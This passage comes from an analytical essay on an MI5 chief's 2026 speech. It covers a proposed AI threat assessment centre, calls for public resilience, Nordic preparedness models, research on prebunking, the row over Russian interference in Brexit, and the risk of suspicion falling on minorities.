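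A joint assessment can miss a plot that none of its contributors knows about, as happened in 2005. On 26 May that year, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre lowered the threat level, having judged that no group had both the intention and the ability to attack Britain. The London suicide bombings followed six weeks later, on 7 July. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee thought the decision had been reasonable on the evidence available, and doubted that it had made the emergency services less alert.

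Britain's most damaging experience of this kind concerned Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that relied on the agreed view of its intelligence assessors, but the weapons did not exist. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 found that the dossier had left out warnings about how limited some of the intelligence was. In response, Britain created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose team maintains the Probability Yardstick.

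A single assessment can still show disagreement. AITAC could give a probability and a confidence rating for each judgement and record any member's dissent. If the AI Security Institute thought a model gave terrorists real uplift but MI5 had seen no terrorist use it successfully, a minister would need to know both, because a compromise wording could lead to the wrong decision.

AITAC will also have to revise its judgements faster than the older centres. Terrorists' intentions can change quickly, but their basic tools, such as knives, vehicles and homemade explosives, change slowly. AI companies release new models several times a year, so an assessment of what AI can do may be out of date within months.

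All the members that Constantin names are government bodies, so AITAC would benefit from outside criticism. The AI Security Institute publishes many of its test results, which academics and companies can challenge. Assessments based on secret intelligence will mostly stay secret, so few people outside government will be able to say when the single version is wrong. The Intelligence and Security Committee is again best placed to do so, by comparing AITAC's early forecasts with what later happened.

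## The appeal for public resilience

While AITAC will advise ministers, McCallum asked the public to treat national security as partly their own business. Stanisland Magazine's *MI5’s Latest Warning Raises Concern of Far-Right Attacks* (2026) quotes him asking people to think of where they live and work, and of "a flicker in the power grid supplying your home", as well as of Ukraine and undersea cables. According to CNN, he wanted the country to focus on resilience and vigilance.

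He had made similar requests before. In a speech covered by techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), he pointed businesses and universities to advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that helps organisations protect their buildings, staff and secrets. A year later he asked for joint work to make Britain a "harder target", according to techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*. In 2026 he seems to have put more emphasis on ordinary people.

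### Three kinds of resilience

Farah Pandith's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations lists the kinds of resilience McCallum named. Systemic resilience concerns critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Societal resilience means withstanding attempts to distort public debate and divide communities. Technological resilience mostly concerns AI.

The widely reported parts of the speech contain no checklist. The table gives examples of what each kind could involve in practice.

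| Who | Systemic | Societal | Technological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Keep water, a torch and a battery radio for a long power cut | Wait for confirmation before sharing a shocking video of a local attack | Install updates; ring back a relative whose voice on the phone might be fake |
| University | Keep copies of research data off the main network | Help students whom a foreign government harasses | Find out who is paying for a partner's AI research |
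| Company | Practise working without computers for a week | Correct false rumours about its staff or premises quickly | Replace equipment that its maker no longer patches |
| Local authority | Know which residents depend on electric medical equipment | Get to know mosques and synagogues before a crisis | Confirm unusual payment requests through a second channel |

Some of these acts are much more useful than others. A torch helps a household cope with a power cut, whereas the company that runs the power station can prevent one, sometimes with a measure as simple as the second login check that some Polish wind and solar farms lacked.

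Governments also have to do the technological work that households can't, such as setting limits on AI. CNN reports McCallum's concern that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could gain new abilities from AI if governments failed to set effective "guardrails".

McCallum called the combined effort a "team of teams". The phrase is best known from a 2015 book by Stanley McChrystal, an American general who had commanded special forces in Iraq. McChrystal found that his units were each excellent but too slow, because information had to travel up one chain of command and down another. He had them share nearly everything and let junior staff act without waiting for permission.

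The "team of teams" idea is harder to apply to a country. McChrystal's units had the same employer and security clearances, while MI5 can't show its intelligence to a warehouse owner. A British version would probably have to work through narrower exchanges. Information would still need to go both ways, or the public would only be a source of tips. For example, a company could report a strange drone, and the police could tell it whether neighbouring firms have seen the same thing.

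### Why MI5 needs the public

The use of proxies is part of the reason for the appeal. A hired arsonist has friends, relatives and colleagues in Britain, some of whom may notice that he has unexplained money or has started filming buildings. A farmer at Fairford rang the police about the vans, but Ashton Evans knew about the Leyton fire and did not report it. Potential recruits are also members of the public, and some would refuse if they knew who they would be working for and how little they were likely to be paid.

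The targets are often privately owned, and have included a warehouse, a television channel, a cargo airline and shops. MI5 cannot guard all such places, so their safety depends mostly on the owners' locks, cameras and passwords.

The argument about division is different because the public's reaction is what the attacker wants. In October 2023, for example, a Moldovan couple stencilled about 250 blue Stars of David on buildings in and around Paris. The paint did very little damage, but it appeared three weeks after Hamas's attack on Israel, and many people took the stars for an antisemitic threat. The French government said that a Russian propaganda network had used more than 1,000 automated accounts to spread photographs of them, and French investigators later linked the operation to the FSB.

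But people cannot simply decide not to react. French Jews had good reason to be afraid that month, because real antisemitic attacks were rising, and a community that ignored every threat in case it was Russian would be in danger. People can, however, delay judgement about who was responsible. RUSI's *Tommy Robinson travelled to Russia. And then inflamed protests in the UK* (2026) is careful in this way about an attack in Belfast. It describes the attack as having "incendiary potential that Moscow may seek to harness", which means that Russia might exploit the attack, not that Russia was behind it.

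### What Britain has in place

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, the police, the fire service and much of the health service to assess local risks, plan for emergencies and warn the public, but households have no such duty. Since May 2024, the government has used a website called Prepare to advise people to store bottled water, tinned food and a torch, and to write down important phone numbers.

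Reporting lines predate the appeal. MI5 tells people to call 999 about an immediate danger or to ring the Anti-Terrorist Hotline. The hotline's name may put off someone who has seen a suspected spy, although counter-terrorism police investigate both espionage and terrorism.

Figures for take-up exist for a few measures, and they vary widely.

| Measure | Who it is for | Known take-up |
|---|---|---|
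| Reports to counter-terrorism police | Anyone | Nearly 31,000 in 2017, of which 21% gave useful intelligence |
| Suspicious email reporting service | Anyone | More than 40 million emails forwarded by 2025 |
| Emergency Alerts, which sound an alarm on mobile phones | Anyone with a recent phone | About 87 million devices within reach of the September 2025 test |
| Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic computer security | Organisations | About 3% of businesses in a 2025 government survey |

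Measures that take little effort have reached the most people. Forwarding an email takes seconds and an alert arrives without anyone asking for it, whereas a small company has to pay for a Cyber Essentials certificate and may have to change how it works. The 3 per cent figure somewhat understates protection, since a company can take the same precautions without the certificate, but it is still a poor result for a scheme that began in 2014.

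The government published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025, covering floods and pandemics as well as hostile states. That November Jarvis announced measures against political interference and spying, including briefings for political parties and £130 million for the following year. The money was partly to enforce the National Security Act and partly to help important businesses protect their inventions. The government also introduced a bill that month to extend cyber-security rules to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' computer systems. In January 2026 it committed more than £210 million, under a further plan, to make its own systems more secure.

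The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that assessors had examined 58 critical government computer systems and found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were also using at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable many of them were. This put ministers in an awkward position when they warned companies about old equipment.

Preparedness at home also seems limited. In a survey reported in the summer of 2026, 69 per cent of people thought it important to be personally prepared for emergencies, but only 14 per cent believed the country was fully ready. Such surveys measure opinions, and many people who call preparation important will not have bought emergency supplies such as water.

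The main new measure McCallum announced in October was AITAC, which does not deal directly with the public. No large preparedness campaign or dedicated funding appears to have followed the speech by early December.

### Sweden and Finland

Swedish law goes much further than Britain's. Every resident of Sweden aged 16 to 70, including foreign citizens, belongs to the country's "total defence" and can be required to help if war threatens. In November 2024 the authorities began sending a booklet, *In case of crisis or war*, to more than five million households. It tells people how to store food, find a shelter, stop heavy bleeding and recognise attempts to mislead them, and asks those who can to prepare to manage alone for a week. Sweden had sent out earlier versions in 2018 and during the Cold War.

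Since 2022 Sweden has also had a Psychological Defence Agency, which tracks foreign disinformation and trains officials and journalists to deal with it. The House of Lords Library defines disinformation as false information spread with deliberate intent to deceive. The Swedish agency limits itself to foreign campaigns, partly to avoid policing what Swedes say to each other.

Finland relies more on buildings and institutions. Owners of large new buildings normally have to include a shelter, and the country's roughly 50,000 shelters have room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Finland has kept stockpiling fuel, grain and medicine since the Cold War ended. Since 1961 it has also run national defence courses that bring together company directors, politicians, editors and officers for several weeks, so many of the people who have to work together in a crisis already know each other. This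 is probably the closest existing example of a "team of teams".

Britain could copy the booklet much more easily than the shelters or the habit of cooperation. Finland has a long border with Russia and fought two wars against the Soviet Union within living memory, so its citizens need less persuading. The effects of either country's preparations are also hard to measure, because both had high public trust before the recent campaigns.

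Sweden's experience also shows the limits of preparing households. In 2023 hackers broke into a Swedish text-message service and sent about 15,000 messages calling for revenge on people who had burned the Koran. Swedish prosecutors blamed the IRGC. The security service has also accused Iran of hiring Swedish gangs to attack Israeli interests, with teenagers among the recruits. A week's supply of food makes a family less dependent on the state after a cyber-attack, but it doesn't stop teenagers from accepting money to carry out violence.

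### Does it help to warn people about manipulation?

Psychologists have tested a method called prebunking, also known as inoculation by analogy with vaccines. Researchers warn people that someone may try to mislead them, show them a weak or comic example of a trick, and explain how it works. They hope people will later recognise the same trick in a message about a different subject.

In the largest early test, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. They ran six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, then showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, YouTube asked some viewers, and a comparison group that had not seen the videos, to identify the technique in a made-up headline. This field test included 22,632 people, and the viewers did about 5 per cent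 better on average.

That is a small effect, but the advertisements cost as little as five US cents a view. If a similar video reached ten million people in Britain, it might cost around $500,000 and help several hundred thousand people spot a trick they would have missed. This estimate assumes that people who can name a technique in a single question, which is all the YouTube test measured, can also spot it elsewhere. The test did not measure what they believed or shared afterwards.

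The effect also fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) used an online game in which players run a fake news operation. The benefit lasted at least three months if the researchers kept testing people, which reminded them of the lesson, but had largely gone after two months without the tests. In five experiments with 11,759 people, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that written and video warnings could still work after a month, while the game's effect faded faster. Reminders of the lesson made the effect last longer. A single national campaign would therefore do less than short reminders before an election or after an attack.

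Some researchers doubt that the games teach people to tell true headlines from false ones. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested other methods on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but they also made people more sceptical of true ones.

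This side effect matters a great deal for state threats. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, argues that some manipulators do not need anyone to believe a particular lie, because "confusion itself has become the strategy". A campaign that taught people to distrust everything would help such manipulators. A trial should therefore show people true headlines as well as false ones, and count it as a failure if belief in both falls equally.

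### The argument about Russia and Brexit

A warning can magnify the threat it describes, and the week of McCallum's speech provided an example. On a podcast the weekend before the speech, Burnham said that on becoming Prime Minister he had asked whether Russia interfered in the 2016 Brexit referendum, and had received a "clear answer" that it had. He was referring only to interference, not to its effect on the result.

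Many people understood Burnham to be making the larger claim, or said they did. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, accused him of implying that the result was illegitimate, and Nigel Farage, a leader of the Leave campaign in 2016, called him a liar. The government spent the Monday clarifying his remarks. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, said that Russia had tried to interfere and failed (Self, *Russian attempts to interfere in Brexit vote failed, Foreign Office minister says*, 2026). Downing Street said that Burnham did not think the interference had affected the result (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Says Brexit Result Was Legitimate Despite Russian Interference*, 2026). Russia had previously denied meddling in the vote and accused Britain of anti-Russian hysteria (CNA, *UK PM Burnham says Russia interfered in 2016 Brexit vote*, 2026).

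On the Tuesday, McCallum confirmed that Russia had targeted the Brexit vote but stressed the difference between "interference attempted and outcome swayed", according to a report in The Independent quoted in *MI5 chief confirms Russian interference in Brexit referendum* (Black, 2026). He thought Russia's online trolls would be "delighted" to be front-page news again. Adler called this the closest he had seen a Director General come to publicly rebuking a sitting prime minister.

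The argument continued the next day, when Burnham accused the Conservatives in Parliament of wanting to "look in the other direction" (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham doubles down on claims about Russian interference in Brexit*). Russian state media also used McCallum's remark. The blog post *brexit, russian bots and burnham* (Your Democracy, 2026) reproduces a story from the state broadcaster RT under a headline about MI5's chief warning against exaggerating Russian influence. The story included his statement that RT's coverage "came in pretty strongly around the referendum", but added that he had given no data.

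McCallum was right that attempts and results differ, but it is less clear how much he could know about the results. Snell (2026) points out in *On Russia, Brexit and an inability to talk to the public* that no British official body has ever investigated whether the interference worked. In 2020 the Intelligence and Security Committee concluded from the evidence it received that the government had "not seen or sought evidence of successful interference". The committee asked for an assessment, and the government replied that one was unnecessary. Snell concludes that nobody, including McCallum, knows whether the interference worked.

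Snell makes a good point about the missing inquiry, but some answers are still more likely than others. Trolls probably did not decide the referendum. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so roughly 635,000 people would have had to switch sides to change the result. The best comparable study, of Russian posts on Twitter before the 2016 American election, found no meaningful connection between the posts and how people voted. That conclusion is less certain for other possible kinds of influence, such as money, because they leave different evidence and would need a different investigation.

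McCallum's advice also leaves officials with a practical difficulty. If they say nothing about interference, people cannot prepare for it and the silence looks like a cover-up when the story comes out, but if they mention it without saying how large it was, some people will assume that it was decisive. Burnham's original statement would have caused less trouble if he had said in it what Russia did, how many people it had probably reached and that no one had measured the effect.

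### Pandith's praise and criticism

Pandith, who has written a book on countering extremism, found it refreshing that McCallum talked about the human side of security. She agreed with him that hostile groups try to break down cohesion, and liked that he treated resilience as something people practise every day. She also wanted the "team of teams" to include AI companies and social media platforms, whose choices affect far more people than any household's.

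Her main complaint was that he underplayed those platforms. McCallum referred to "polarizing algorithms" and to what they feed teenagers in their bedrooms, but Pandith thought this too brief for something that creates echo chambers and draws people towards violence. The criticism has some force, because a parent can talk to a teenager about a video but cannot see why the platform recommended it or stop it from recommending another. But MI5 does not regulate social media. The regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of foreign interference on their services. McCallum could have mentioned this requirement without stepping outside his role.

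Pandith also wanted to hear more about young people. McCallum said that extreme right-wing terrorism "continues to skew young" and mentioned a 13-year-old under investigation by MI5. Pandith argued that governments have done too little since 2001 to understand how children become radicalised, and that they need separate approaches for different ages. Her argument also applies to state threats, given that the Swedish cases involved teenagers and one of the Leyton arsonists was 19.

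The third omission was hate, a word Pandith said did not appear in the speech. She cited a 7 per cent rise in hate crimes in England and Wales in the year to March 2026, with religious hate crimes against Muslims up 15 per cent and those against Jews up 10 per cent. These figures come from police records, which, like MI5's caseload, can rise without any increase in the underlying acts. But her argument does not depend on exact figures, because a foreign state can more easily set communities against each other when they are already afraid.

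### Does the appeal shift the burden?

One worry is that the state could use the message that "everyone has a role" to hand the public work it should do itself. A shop owner who already pays taxes for protection from foreign governments may reasonably object to buying security cameras as well. The costs are also harder for some organisations to meet. A bank can afford a security team, but a charity that sends aid to Ukraine may have only a few volunteers, even though it may be a more likely target.

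Organisations must do some of the work themselves, since civil servants cannot install updates on a factory's computers. This is the usual reply to the objection, and it justifies asking the factory to act but not leaving it to pay for everything. The government already shares security costs in some cases. In October 2025, after an attack on a Manchester synagogue in which two worshippers died, it raised that year's funding for security at Jewish sites to £28 million and added £10 million to protect mosques and other Muslim sites. A similar grant for organisations that a foreign state has threatened would answer much of the objection.

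Sweden's arrangement is also more balanced than a simple appeal. Residents must prepare and may have to serve, and in return the authorities must give them specific instructions and maintain shelters. McCallum's request placed no legal burden on anyone, but it was much vaguer about what people could expect back.

### Vigilance and suspicion

The other worry is that people asked to look out for foreign agents will suspect others because of where they come from. British Iranians, Chinese students and Russian exiles are likely to come under suspicion, though many of them are targets of the Iranian, Chinese and Russian governments. Someone who fled Tehran may stop reporting threats if his neighbours have treated him as a suspect.

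In 2018 the US Justice Department began its China Initiative to combat economic espionage. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, several of whom were later acquitted or had their cases dropped. The department ended the initiative in 2022, partly because it was perceived to treat people of Chinese origin differently. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers. The sample was not random and frightened people may have been more likely to answer, but even half that figure would be a serious loss to American science. MI5's alert to universities could have a similar effect if departments responded by avoiding Chinese colleagues instead of checking one institute's money.

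British cases also suggest that nationality is a poor guide. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse did not know they were working for Russia. In 2017 almost four in five of the public's reports to the police gave no useful intelligence. Most of those callers probably acted in good faith. A false alarm about a parked van does little harm, but one about a person can bring the police to an innocent family's door. It would help if official advice described behaviour, such as someone filming a fence or offering cash for a small "job", and made clear that an accent or a passport is not a reason to call.

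Minorities may also take an appeal for vigilance as a sign that officials have only just noticed their situation. McCallum mentioned synagogues and mosques that had to install extra security, and warned that extreme anti-Muslim grievance was "tipping into terrorist intent". Begum (2026), in *MCB Comment on Head of MI5 Warning on Terrorist Intent*, replied for the Muslim Council of Britain: "We are well past that point." The statement named Mohammed Saleem, whom a far-right terrorist murdered in 2013 before bombing three mosques, and Makram Ali, who died in 2017 when another far-right terrorist drove a van into worshippers in Finsbury Park.
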